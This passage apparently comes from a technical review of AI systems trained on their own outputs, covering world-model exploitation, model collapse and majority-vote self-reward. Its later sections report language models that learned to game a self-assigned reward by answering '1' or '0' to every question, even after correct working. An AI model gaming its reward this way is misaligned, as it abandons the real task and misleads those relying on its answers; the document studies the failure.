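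A setting called temperature controlled how random the simulator was. At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Agents trained there survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the simulator but only 193 in the real game, fewer than the 210 from random play. At a temperature of 1.15, agents averaged 918 steps in the simulator and 1,092 in the real game. The extra randomness made the simulator harder than the real game and made its flaws harder to exploit.

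Even small, unbiased errors can mislead an agent that picks the best-looking plan. Suppose 100 plans are each really worth 10 points, and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. The best-looking plan will appear to be worth about 15 points, because picking the highest estimate favours plans whose estimates are too high.

If the agent carries out that plan in the real environment, it gets 10 points and can correct the estimate. An agent with only a fixed dataset can keep preferring the plan without ever seeing the real result. But acting does not help with plans that the model underrates. The bacteria that never ran, for example, were acting in their actual simulated environment the whole time.

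Chen and colleagues compared agents that gathered their own data with agents that learned from those records. They also tested whether a better world model would close the gap by giving the record-trained agents the same world model as the agent that had gathered the data. The record-trained agents still performed worse, by a lot on some tasks and only slightly on others, so part of the problem lay in how they had learned to act. Training only on the later records, from when the original agent was already skilled, made performance worse because those records covered fewer situations.

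Performance usually recovered when the agents gathered an extra 10 percent of data themselves from real experience. In another version, an agent gathered data only when its model's error was at least 35 percent higher on the agent's own test runs than on the records. This agent needed less than 6 percent extra data on average.

### Recent agents trained in world models

An agent can learn a hard task without any new experience. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft by learning only from recorded play. Obtaining them takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent practised inside a world model, and every practice run began from a recorded situation. Training also penalised it for straying too far from a copy of itself that imitated the recorded players. Both measures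 kept it close to situations that the world model had data about.

According to *RENEW* (2026), designers usually respond to exploitation with such caution, keeping the agent near its data or penalising it for entering states where the model is uncertain. This makes sense when the agent cannot gather more data, but if it can, the same penalty would make it avoid the situations it most needs to learn about. *RENEW* proposes instead to correct the model's predictions using people's preferences between trajectories.

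In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) used policies that exploited errors in their learned world models to find and correct those errors. They trained robots from scratch inside the models, without demonstrations. When a policy earned an unrealistically high reward by exploiting an error, they ran it on the real robot and retrained the model on the resulting data. They did this seven times for a humanoid that had to grasp and lift a box, which supplied 4.4 of the 20.9 hours of training data. The final policy worked on the real robot without further training.

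*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar fix in a simulated task with a robot arm. The world model predicted that a cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed, and more planning could not correct this error. The researchers ran the planner in the task's simulator, added its failures to the data, and retrained both the model and the planner. On the harder version of the task, success rose from 83.4 to 88.6 percent with one world model and from 66.6 to 84.8 percent with another. The researchers do not yet know when the planner will start exploiting the model's errors again.

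Language models can also serve as simulators. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated text adventure that tried dancing in a closet. In the simulator's output, the agent could not dance there but earned ten points anyway. The agent concluded that amusing actions earn points, and this changed what it did next. The evidence was self-generated because the training system invented the observation. Trying to dance once in the real game would have tested the conclusion, but a simulator that repeats the mistake will only confirm it.

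Training in simulation can nevertheless work better than training in the real environment. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, cites a system in which one language model both simulates the environment and assigns the rewards. Agents trained this way beat agents trained in the real environment on OfficeBench, a test of office tasks, perhaps because the simulator gave more consistent feedback. But the survey also describes the risk of "hallucination drift", in which the simulator's responses become less realistic as the agent explores situations missing from the simulator's training data.

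*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) likewise traces errors in video world models to gaps in their data. It uses signals from the model to predict where these errors will occur, then rewards an agent for collecting data there. This method adapted a model with 350 million parameters to an environment absent from its training data, using as few as 50 recorded runs.

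### From small simulations to large systems

The bacteria show how a bad bootstrap can happen, but their 36 percent failure rate is weak evidence of how often it happens elsewhere, because that rate depends on their random starting beliefs and on their looking only one step ahead. A large pretrained model starts with beliefs drawn from far more data, so it might underrate good actions less often. But it might instead be so confident in a mistake that a reward for information would not lead it to check.

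Small worlds also make exploration look easier than it is. A humanoid that moved its joints at random, for example, would rarely pick up a box. The bacteria learned as much by acting at random as by deliberately seeking information, because there were so few things to try. When Tschantz and colleagues repeated the comparison in a larger space, the agents that sought information learned much more accurate models than those that acted at random. Random wandering did well in Bhaskara and Wang's grid partly because no obstacles blocked the way to the learnable half.

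Tschantz and colleagues had a complete reference model for the bacteria, but nobody has one for a humanoid robot in a real room. Some errors in the robot's model show up when it fails, but a robot that lifts the box every time may still be wrong about a faster method it never tries.

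## Experiments on models trained on their own output

An agent that trains inside a learned simulator may treat an invented observation as real experience. Developers create a longer loop of this kind when they train a model on text or images from an earlier model, then train a third model on the second model's output. None of these models has to act in the world or choose what to observe, so any false beliefs that build up this way come from evidence the models generated themselves.

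### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

Suppose adult heights in some country follow a bell curve with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. A statistician measures N = 100 people and calculates the mean and variance of their heights. She then throws the measurements away, draws 100 imaginary heights from a bell curve with that mean and variance, fits a new curve to those, and repeats the process.

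A sample's variance around its own mean is on average slightly smaller than the variance of the curve it came from. If v_t is the variance after t rounds, then

E[v_{t+1} | v_t] = (1 − 1/N) × v_t.

With N = 100, the expected variance falls by 1 percent a round, and half of it is gone after about 69 rounds. Meanwhile the mean wanders, because each sample's average differs a little from the mean of the curve that produced it. Each round adds v_t/N to the expected squared error of the mean. These additions shrink along with the variance, and they sum to

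(v_0/N) × [1 + (1 − 1/N) + (1 − 1/N)² + …] = v_0.

In the limit, the curve narrows to a single height. The root-mean-square distance between that height and the true mean is one original standard deviation, or 10 cm. About half of all runs end within 5 cm of the true mean, but a minority end much further away. A statistician whose run ended at 178 cm would be certain that everyone in the country is exactly 178 cm tall, and all her latest data would support that belief.

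Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the variance still tends to zero when each estimate divides by N − 1 instead of N, the textbook correction that makes the variance estimate correct on average. The collapse takes a number of rounds roughly proportional to N. The average variance over many runs stays at the original level only because a few runs with enormous variance offset the others. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* (2026) proves that no estimation method can do fundamentally better without outside help.

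Bigger samples help if they grow fast enough. If the statistician doubles her sample every round, she loses 1 percent of the variance, then 0.5, then 0.25, and never more than about 2 percent in total. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, proves that such models collapse unless the data grow quickly enough or the old data stay in use.

A similar result holds for language models. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a model that learns how often each word follows a given phrase. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is", 70 percent of the training examples continue with "Canberra" and 30 percent with "Sydney". If each new model learns only from n samples of the previous model's output, the chance that two samples differ is multiplied by 1 − 1/n on average each round, until only one word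 remains. The paper proves that each word's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability. If the process were repeated many times from the same starting data, about 70 percent of the runs would end with a model that predicts only "Canberra", and the rest with one that predicts only "Sydney".

The average belief over all lineages never changes, but each lineage moves from reasonable doubt to certainty, and some become certain of a falsehood. This happens because the two answers cannot both be true. In a story that begins "Once upon a time there was a", either "princess" or "dragon" can come next without being false. A lineage that stops producing "dragon" writes less varied stories, but it has not acquired a false belief about dragons.

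Rare words disappear first. By a formula that Suresh and colleagues derive, a word that appears once in the original data has about a 16 percent chance of surviving ten rounds of resampling, compared with over 99 percent for a word that appears 30 times. They conclude that models could forget common words very slowly. But a fact that only one document mentions is, like a rare word, likely to disappear early.

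### Replacing the data or keeping it

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to this problem and popularised the term "model collapse" with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They then fine-tuned a series of models, each on text that its predecessor had generated.

The researchers measured the models' perplexity on real text. Perplexity is the exponential of average surprisal, so a perplexity of 50 means that the model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 50 equally likely words. Perplexity rose at first, then fell back and levelled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*. The later models also produced text that the original model would never have produced. According to *Synthetic Data Distorts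 Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, keeping even 10 percent real data greatly reduced the decline in the 2023 version of this work.

Le (2026) repeated the experiment in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, keeping human text out of the prompts as well as the training data. Over ten generations, perplexity on real text rose from 47 to 102, and the training data kept only 59 percent of its rare words. Perplexity levelled off at 68 when 10 percent of each generation's data was fresh human text, and at 52 when 50 percent was. This is a single-author study of small models, but the results were consistent across five repetitions.

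Both experiments discarded the old data at every round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with accumulating data, where each model trains on the original data plus everything earlier models generated. They trained small language models from scratch on children's stories. Over five rounds, error on held-out stories rose when they replaced the data, and stayed level or fell when they accumulated it. By the eighth round of replacement, one model was producing nonsense such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant".

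Accumulation also means training on more data, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues tried replacing the data with equally large amounts of purely synthetic text. Performance still declined, though more slowly. The original stories therefore mattered for more than their contribution to the total. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those stories, so the experiment measured loss of fidelity to a machine-written source.)

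They explain the difference with a simple model in which each round fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Under replacement, every round adds the same amount to the squared error, which grows without limit. Under accumulation, the newest batch is only 1/i of the data at round i, so it moves the estimate by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total can never exceed

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6,

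or about 1.64 times the first round's error. If each round instead uses i times as much purely synthetic data, it adds 1/i, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows slowly but without limit.

When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, error rose slowly even with accumulated data. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

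Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, calculated what accumulation does to the bell curve. The expected variance tends to a fraction

sin(π/√N) / (π/√N)

of its original value, and the expected squared error of the mean tends to the remaining fraction. For N = 100, the statistician keeps 98 percent of the variance, and her mean ends up about 1.3 cm from the truth, compared with 10 cm under replacement. Her first 100 real measurements would already have left her about 1 cm out. This protection lasts even though the share of real measurements in her data shrinks towards zero, because later batches have less and less influence on the fit.

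A developer may not be able to afford to train on an ever-growing dataset. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested a third method, in which all the data accumulate but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. In five tasks, error was higher than with full accumulation and lower than with replacement, and it usually levelled off. They also fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, and found that replacement made them worse while accumulation did not. A small amount of synthetic data reduced error when real data were scarce, but any amount increased it when real data were plentiful.

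Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found that the ratio of synthetic to real data has to approach zero to avoid what they call collapse, according to Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) in *LLM Web Dynamics*. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* that a synthetic share of 1 percent can stop larger datasets from improving performance.

The height example shows how such a small share can matter. Suppose 1 percent of a dataset comes from a model that overstates heights by 5 cm, which raises the overall average by 0.05 cm. With 100 people in the dataset, the typical sampling error is 1 cm, too large for anyone to notice the bias. With a million people, the sampling error is only 0.01 cm, so the synthetic data cause most of the remaining error, and collecting more data in the same proportions will not remove that bias. The estimate is still accurate to within a millimetre,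 though, and most people would not call so small an error a collapse.

### What researchers mean by collapse

Gerstgrasser and colleagues call it collapse when error keeps growing from round to round, while Dohmatob and colleagues' sense concerns whether more data still reduces the error. Both can be right about the same model. Schaeffer and colleagues annotated 28 papers and found eight definitions, which they sort into three families:

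- Error on real data gets worse. It may rise at all, rise catastrophically, or grow without limit.
- The outputs change shape. Variety may shrink towards zero, rare cases may vanish, distinct groups may vanish or blur together, or outputs may appear that the real data would never contain.
- More data becomes less useful than it would be if all of it were real.

Because of these differences, researchers have disagreed about how to interpret the same graph. One team trained an image generator partly on its own pictures of faces, and a standard measure of error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team called this collapse because error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues, noting that error had stopped rising, said the models had avoided collapse.

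Schaeffer and colleagues find that the meaning of "collapse" also shifts within Shumailov's work. The 2023 version defines early collapse as the loss of rare cases and late collapse as the blurring of distinct groups. But its proof about bell curves shows that expected error grows without limit because the mean wanders, and its language experiment shows strange new text appearing while average error levels off. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many of the alarming results depend on developers deleting all their real data, which developers do not do, but they consider the loss of rare cases a real threat. Several of them also worked on the accumulation papers, so this is partly a defence of their own position. Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, likewise describe the experimental evidence as fragmented and are building a common set of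 tests.

Most of these definitions are poor measures of false belief. Average error can rise because a model has become vague, and variety can shrink while everything the model writes remains true. The definition based on outputs that real data would never contain comes closest, but how common a sentence is doesn't determine whether it is true.

### Loss of variety

Some of the longest experiments measure only how varied a model's outputs are. *SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) ran 50 generations of training on a fixed set of 1,000 short passages about technology, mixed with synthetic continuations of them. In one version, every generation started from the same base model, while in the other, each generation continued from the weights of the last. The researchers gave every model the same prompts, converted its answers into 384-dimensional vectors, and measured how widely the vectors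 were spread.

Their main measure, a logarithm of the volume that the points occupy, fell by 151 when they restarted from the base model and by 1,537 when they carried the weights forward. Averaged over the 384 dimensions, the variance of the answers fell to about two-thirds of its starting value with restarts and to less than 2 percent without them. The sharpest decline began around generation 20.

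This suggests that inheriting weights can greatly speed up the loss of variety, but the comparison uses only one dataset. A second, more conservative measure from the same study barely changed when the weights carried over, though it fell by 142 when they did not. Gu and colleagues interpret this disagreement as an early warning sign of collapse. An engineer who used only the second measure would have wrongly concluded that the model with inherited weights was healthier.

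Models can also become more alike by reading each other's output, without any retraining. Wang and colleagues gave three chat models a pool of 20 human posts about cryptocurrencies. At each step, each model read a random half of the pool and wrote one sentence about Bitcoin's prospects, which was then added to the pool. After 60 steps, models had written 90 percent of the posts. The distance between the three models' answers had fallen from about 20 to about 5, and each model had begun to give nearly the same answer every time.

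Part of this convergence may come from the design. Each model read 10 posts at the start and about 100 by the end, and large random samples from one pool resemble each other more than small ones do. Nobody knew what would happen to Bitcoin, so the experiment shows that agreement grew but cannot show whether the models were agreeing on something false. It would still be a mistake to treat three matching forecasts as three independent opinions.

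In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) work out which models in a network will degrade when they retrain on each other's output. Their theorems cover linear regression and a broad class of other statistical models. They say a model has collapsed if its error is much larger than it would have been with the same amount of real data.

In one of their examples, a model that learns only from itself collapses. A second model learns from that one and also from a stable source, such as real data, and it collapses too. A third model never trains on real data directly, but its error stays under control because it learns only from a model whose sources are stable. Whether a model collapses therefore depends on whether any of its direct or indirect sources is cut off from stable data, not just on whether it trains on real data itself.

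### Loss of facts

A model can start to get facts wrong while still writing fluently. Keisha and colleagues tested for this by repeatedly fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model, on Wikipedia text in which 25, 50 or 100 percent of the passages had synthetic continuations. After each round, they asked the model 100 questions in each of five subjects, such as geography and world religions, and recorded its accuracy and confidence.

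The paper describes three stages. At first, the model answers as accurately as before. Next, its accuracy falls, but it still gives confident answers in the right format. Finally, it stops following instructions, and its accuracy drops close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. With fully synthetic data, the second stage came early and the third followed. With 25 percent synthetic data, accuracy held up until the later generations.

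One question asked which group the ancient Indian warrior class and a movement of wandering ascetics had both opposed. The correct answer is "Brahminic orthodoxy". In the 50 percent condition, the model gave that answer in generations 1, 2 and 4. By generation 6 it had switched to "legalistic asceticism", with a probability of 90 percent, which rose to 98 percent by generation 11. In the fully synthetic condition, the model switched to the same wrong answer by generation 2 and was producing gibberish by generation 11.

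Average fluency would not reveal this kind of error, but the study is weak evidence of how often it happens. The original model also got that question wrong, with a probability of 77 percent, so the example does not show a steady decline from knowledge to error. The experiment used one small model, and its three conditions did not include fine-tuning on real text alone, which might also have made the model forget some facts. The main text and the appendix define the mixing proportion in opposite ways, but the results make sense only under the main text's definition. The ordering of the three conditions is the best reason to think that synthetic text contributed to the decline.

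When Keisha and colleagues used Wikipedia passages related to world religions, accuracy in that subject fell by only 0.05 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.84 points for general text. Over 14 generations, that is a loss of less than 1 point instead of about 12. The related passages may have repeatedly retrained the model on facts it was tested on, in which case the method would do little for other subjects.

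Le's experiments separate two ways of losing facts. A copy can leave a fact out, or it can faithfully pass on a fact that is no longer true. Let r be the chance that fresh human text supplies a given fact, k the chance that a copy preserves it, and u the chance that the fact has changed since the last generation. If q_t is the share of facts that generation t has right, then

q_{t+1} = r + (1 − r) × k × (1 − u) × q_t.

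Suppose r is 0.3 and k is 0.8. If no facts change, q settles at 68 percent. If one fact in ten changes each generation, q settles at 60 percent. With the same rate of change but perfect copying (k = 1), q settles at 81 percent, and the remaining 19 percent includes answers that used to be correct.

To test this, Le invented 2,000 people, assigned each to one of 50 cities, and trained OPT-125M on sentences such as "X lives in Y". Each generation trained on a mixture of current facts and the previous model's output, and between generations some people moved house. The results below are averaged over generations 6 to 10, with 30 percent fresh text in the training mixture.

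| Training | Nobody moves: correct | 40 percent move each generation: correct | 40 percent move: outdated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from the original model | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Continue from the previous model | 65% | 28% | 21% |
| Only fresh text, restarting | 55% | 53% | at most 3% |

An outdated answer is a false belief in the plain sense, and the model's training data support it, much like the assistant's outdated note about the train service. But the assistant could send another request, while these models can learn of a move only if somebody writes about it.

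The other wrong answers are harder to interpret because Le's test always picks the city to which the model assigns the highest probability. A model with no information about where someone lives still gets a wrong answer instead of a blank. The restarted models' low accuracy when nobody moves is therefore mostly evidence that they lacked this information. None of their answers in that condition were outdated, since nobody had moved.

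Continuing from the previous model's weights raised accuracy in all of these comparisons, even though Gu and colleagues found that it destroyed variety. The two results are compatible because the weights retain facts that the current generation's text omits, including some that are no longer true. In a separate test on scientific abstracts, Le found that inherited weights made models worse at predicting rare words, so a method that helps models retain facts can also reduce variety.

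### Filtering with an outside check

Developers usually filter a model's output before training on it, and the result depends on what information the filter adds. An outside check, such as a search in a reliable atlas, can reverse the drift even if it makes mistakes. In the earlier example, the model answers "Canberra" 70 percent of the time and "Sydney" 30 percent. If the check accepts the right answer 90 percent of the time and the wrong one 30 percent of the time, the accepted answers have three times the original odds of being right. If each new model matches the proportions in its filtered training data, accuracy rises from 70 percent to 88, then 95, then 98.

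Now suppose the check is biased on this question, perhaps because it relies on a website that repeats the common mistake. It accepts "Sydney" 90 percent of the time and "Canberra" only 60 percent. The model's accuracy falls to 61 percent after one round and 4 percent after ten. The check may be right about almost every other capital, but that does not prevent this error. On each question, repeated filtering pushes the model towards whichever answer the check accepts more often and makes it more confident in that answer.

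Le summarises work by several teams who found that checking synthetic data for correctness can prevent collapse, and by Yi and colleagues, who showed that a verifier can raise a model only to the verifier's own level. Selecting for a high score also tends to narrow the outputs, even when their average quality improves, so an outside check can keep a model's answers true while they become less varied.

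Many filters select text that looks typical without testing whether it is true, for example by keeping the samples to which a model assigns the highest probability. In the height example, this would mean drawing 200 imaginary heights and keeping the 100 closest to the mean. The standard deviation would fall from 10 cm to about 3.8 cm after one round and about 1.4 cm after two. Without the filter, the same narrowing would usually take well over a hundred rounds.

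Le tested this with OPT-125M by keeping the most likely half of its samples each generation. After ten generations, the training data retained 5 percent of its rare words, compared with 57 percent when Le kept a random half. In a simpler model that predicts each word from the previous two, a filter that preferred rare words kept more of them but made perplexity on human text rise faster, because it also kept the mistakes around those words.

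*Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about internal filters. It proves that a model can, under certain conditions, avoid collapse by filtering its outputs according to its own confidence, even with purely synthetic data. Such a filter could work if the model is usually more confident when it is right. But if the model starts out favouring "Sydney", a filter that keeps its favourite answer will only strengthen the mistake. (Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own most frequent answer carries the same risk.)

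Fresh text and outside checks also take time. Le models a population in which a correct answer is worth 1, the effort of finding it independently subtracts 0.3, and asking an AI model subtracts almost nothing. Whatever people write becomes training data for the next model. If the model is right more than 70 percent of the time, asking it is worth more on average than finding the answer independently, so fewer people do original work and the next model gets worse. If it is right less often, more people go back to finding answers themselves. Its accuracy settles at 70 percent, and people end up no better off than without it.

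That bleak result holds only if everyone faces the same research costs. When costs vary, people with high research costs benefit from the model. Everyone can benefit if answers are easy to check. If checking costs 0.05, and people look for the answer themselves whenever the check fails, accuracy settles at about 93 percent. Le has studied this part only through mathematics and simulation, without real users or trained models.

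## Experiments on models that grade their own answers

In reinforcement learning, developers adjust a single model after every batch of questions to make rewarded responses more likely, rather than training a new model on an old one's output. For maths problems, the reward usually depends on whether the final answer matches a known correct one. Correct answers are expensive to collect, so several groups have tried using the model's own answers instead.

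The most common method is majority-vote reward, which Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, apply as follows:

1. The model answers each question in a batch many times, with some randomness, so that its answers can differ.
2. A program finds the most common final answer to each question.
3. Every response that ends in that answer earns a reward of 1, and every other response earns 0.
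4. The training algorithm makes the rewarded responses slightly more likely, and the updated model answers the next batch.

Nobody compares an answer with the correct one, so the reward is self-generated evidence. The reward can still be useful. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60 percent of the time and gives the same wrong answer otherwise. The most common of 32 answers is then right about 87 percent of the time. But if the model is right only 40 percent of the time, the most common answer is right only 13 percent of the time.

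He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what repeated voting does to one question on its own. If p is the probability of the majority answer, training fully on one round of votes would multiply the odds p/(1 − p) by

e^(1/β),

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. With β = 1, a probability of 60 percent would rise to 80 percent after one round and 92 after two. Real updates go only part of the way each time. He and colleagues prove that the model nevertheless becomes certain of whichever answer won the first vote, as long as the same answer keeps winning.

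### A perfect score for one fixed answer

A model that always agrees with itself earns the maximum reward, whether it solves every problem or answers "1" to every question. A model that gets each problem right 60 percent of the time and scatters its other answers earns an average reward of about 0.6, so it could earn more by ignoring the questions and always answering "1". Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, point out that answering "0" to every maths problem would work just as well.

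Shafayat and colleagues found that a model can learn this strategy through training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model, with 32 answers per problem, and tested it on competition problems outside the training data. On two of three training sets, rewarding answers that matched the majority worked about as well as rewarding correct answers, and accuracy roughly doubled.

The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as with true labels, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while accuracy with true labels kept rising gradually. The self-assigned reward jumped as accuracy fell. After 1,200 steps, the model answered almost every question with a few incoherent words followed by a 1. For example, its whole response to a problem about perfect squares was the word "espionage" and a 1 in the answer box.

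A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO. To try to prevent collapse in a smaller model, He and colleagues tuned four training settings, including the number of answers per question. Even with the most stable combination, the smaller model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

A model can collapse in this way and still be able to work out the answer. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority-vote reward. One question asked how to prepare a sucrose solution of a given strength with 100 grams of water. The model correctly calculated that this required 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0, and both responses earned the full reward.

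These responses are poor evidence that the model believed the amount of sucrose was zero, since its working gave the right figure. Training had changed what it put in the answer box. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes this shortcut, in which a model can earn more reward by making a frequent answer more likely without improving the reasoning that leads to it. The paper proposes leaving the words of the final answer out of the update, so that training acts only on the reasoning. When models trained on unlabelled test questions, this method prevented collapse and scored 4.24 points higher than ordinary majority voting.

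### Why wrong labels can cancel out

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that training a model on its own majority vote sometimes corrects a wrong majority answer, which could not happen if the training only made the model surer of its first choice. The paper tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 134 hard test problems, almost none of which were in the training data. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, it was right on 13 of those 66 and had become wrong on only three of the other 68.

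Their explanation is that all questions share the same model parameters. Each update adds up the adjustments from a batch of 64 to 128 questions, so a question's own label accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question. A single wrong label therefore does little damage, but many wrong labels might do more by pushing the parameters in the same direction.

Suppose a fraction ε of the labels in a batch of B questions are wrong. Wilson and colleagues split the resulting update into a part that points the same way as the update from true labels and a part that points sideways. If R is the length of the sideways part divided by the length of the true-label update, then

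R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g].

Here s_e is the typical size of the sideways error from one wrong label, and s_g is the typical size of one question's true-label adjustment. ρ_e measures how closely the errors from different questions align in direction, and ρ_g measures the same for the true-label adjustments. A value of 0 means the directions are unrelated.

Suppose half the labels are wrong, s_e equals s_g, and ρ_g is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated, R falls from 0.29 for a batch of 256 questions to 0.05 for a batch of 10,000, because the errors mostly cancel while the useful adjustments partly add up. If ρ_e is also 0.02, R only falls from 0.54 to 0.50, and no batch size brings it below 0.5.

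In Qwen3-4B-Base, the true-label adjustments had an average alignment of 0.022 on questions where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The errors from voting had an alignment of 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a completely random reward.

The researchers then compared whole updates by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Even two true-label updates had cosines of only 0.37 to 0.84 when they came from different questions, so Wilson and colleagues corrected for this sampling noise. The corrected cosine between majority-vote and true-label updates was between 0.997 and 1.013 in five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. (Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.)

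To separate the effect of the number of grading errors from the effect of their direction, they also flipped some of the correct grades for responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In one version they chose the grades to flip at random. In the other they marked the longest correct responses as incorrect and the shortest incorrect ones as correct, so the errors consistently favoured short responses.

| Share of grades flipped | Cosine with the true-label update: random flips | Cosine: flips by length |
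|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Flipping grades at random shortens the expected update but doesn't change its direction. If the true reward is r and each grade flips with probability ε, the average reward becomes (1 − 2ε)r + ε. The added ε cancels because training compares each response with the average for the same question. When 30 percent of grades are flipped, the expected update is 40 percent of its normal length. With the length rule, the same share of wrong grades turned the update by about 97 degrees, so it no longer moved the model in the correct direction.

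Rahman and colleagues replaced a share of the true labels with the wrong answer that the model gave most often, which is a harder test than using random wrong answers. Qwen models still improved on maths and science when 70 percent of the labels were wrong. Llama models on those subjects, and a Qwen model on graph puzzles, got worse results once the share reached 50 percent. They attribute much of the difference in tolerance to what the models learned before reinforcement learning began.

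### From scattered errors to a shared one

Wilson and colleagues' result compares the two updates at a given point in training. It does not guarantee that two training runs will end in the same place, and theirs did not. On 500 test problems, the majority of 64 answers was right 74.7 percent of the time before training. This rose to 77.2 percent after 20 steps of majority-vote training and 84.5 percent after 20 steps with true labels. The gains for single answers were closer, at 23.7 and 26.2 percentage points respectively. So majority-vote training made the model give its majority answer more reliably but did much less to improve that answer.

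Wilson and colleagues' runs were also short, lasting 26 steps of 256 questions each, or about 6,700 questions in total. Shafayat and colleagues used only 16 questions per step, so their peak on DAPO came after roughly 6,400 to 9,600 questions. The models and data differ, but Wilson and colleagues may have stopped at about the stage where performance in the earlier experiment began to decline.

The majority-vote run showed small warning signs. The gap between the self-assigned reward and true accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15, while it barely changed in the true-label run. The errors from different steps also pointed in slightly similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.03 compared with 0.001 for a random reward, so they accumulated a little faster than unrelated errors would have.

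Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mechanism by which a small shared error could take over. Imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions, with three answers per vote. If it says "yes" to a question with probability p, the average push towards "yes" is

p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

Suppose the model answers "yes" 60 percent of the time on half the questions and 40 percent of the time on the rest. The pushes are +0.048 and −0.048, so they cancel and the model develops no overall bias towards "yes". If chance then raises every probability of "yes" by one percentage point, the pushes become +0.052 and −0.044. The net push is now towards "yes" on every question, which increases the imbalance.

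If the model had started out more certain, at 90 and 10 percent, the same change would have produced pushes of +0.067 and −0.076. The net push would have been toward "no", reducing the imbalance. In Ding's model, a shared preference grows only while enough questions remain undecided, with probabilities between about 21 and 79 percent.

Training on votes makes the model more certain about each question, so there is a race. If the model becomes certain quickly, the shared preference stops growing before it changes many answers. With more questions, the model trains on each one less often and stays undecided for longer, but every question continues to feed the shared preference. Collapse becomes likely when the number of questions exceeds roughly

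N_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G),

where δ is the size of the initial random imbalance and λ is how strongly the shared preference affects each answer. G is smaller when the model starts out more certain.

In one set of simulations, the model began with 62 percent confidence in its preferred answers, which were right on 80 percent of the questions. With 536 questions, about half the runs collapsed. In earlier experiments by He and colleagues, language models trained stably on 128 problems or fewer but exploited the reward when trained on 512 or more. Ding chose the value of λ, so the similarity between 536 and 512 is a coincidence, but in both studies adding questions could cause collapse.

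Larger batches help less than one might expect from Wilson and colleagues' formula. They average out errors specific to each question, but not a general preference for one answer, which affects every question in the batch. In Ding's model, batch size has only a logarithmic effect on the critical number of questions.

Ding also trained a small neural network to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. A version designed so that it could not favour the same answer on every input never collapsed. Collapse returned when Ding restored a shared bias. However, measurements of the network before training underestimated how often it would collapse, so the theory does not yet provide a reliable safety limit.

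In another test, Ding added a reward for keeping the network's answers balanced between "yes" and "no". The network stopped giving the same answer every time, but its accuracy still fell to chance. Its answers followed a pattern in the inputs unrelated to the task. Checking only for repeated answers would not have revealed this failure, because the answers were varied and confident.

The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. A capable model's early mistakes mostly differ from question to question, so they cancel out and the model improves. Continued training on its own votes can then strengthen an error shared across questions, which does not cancel out.

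### Misconceptions

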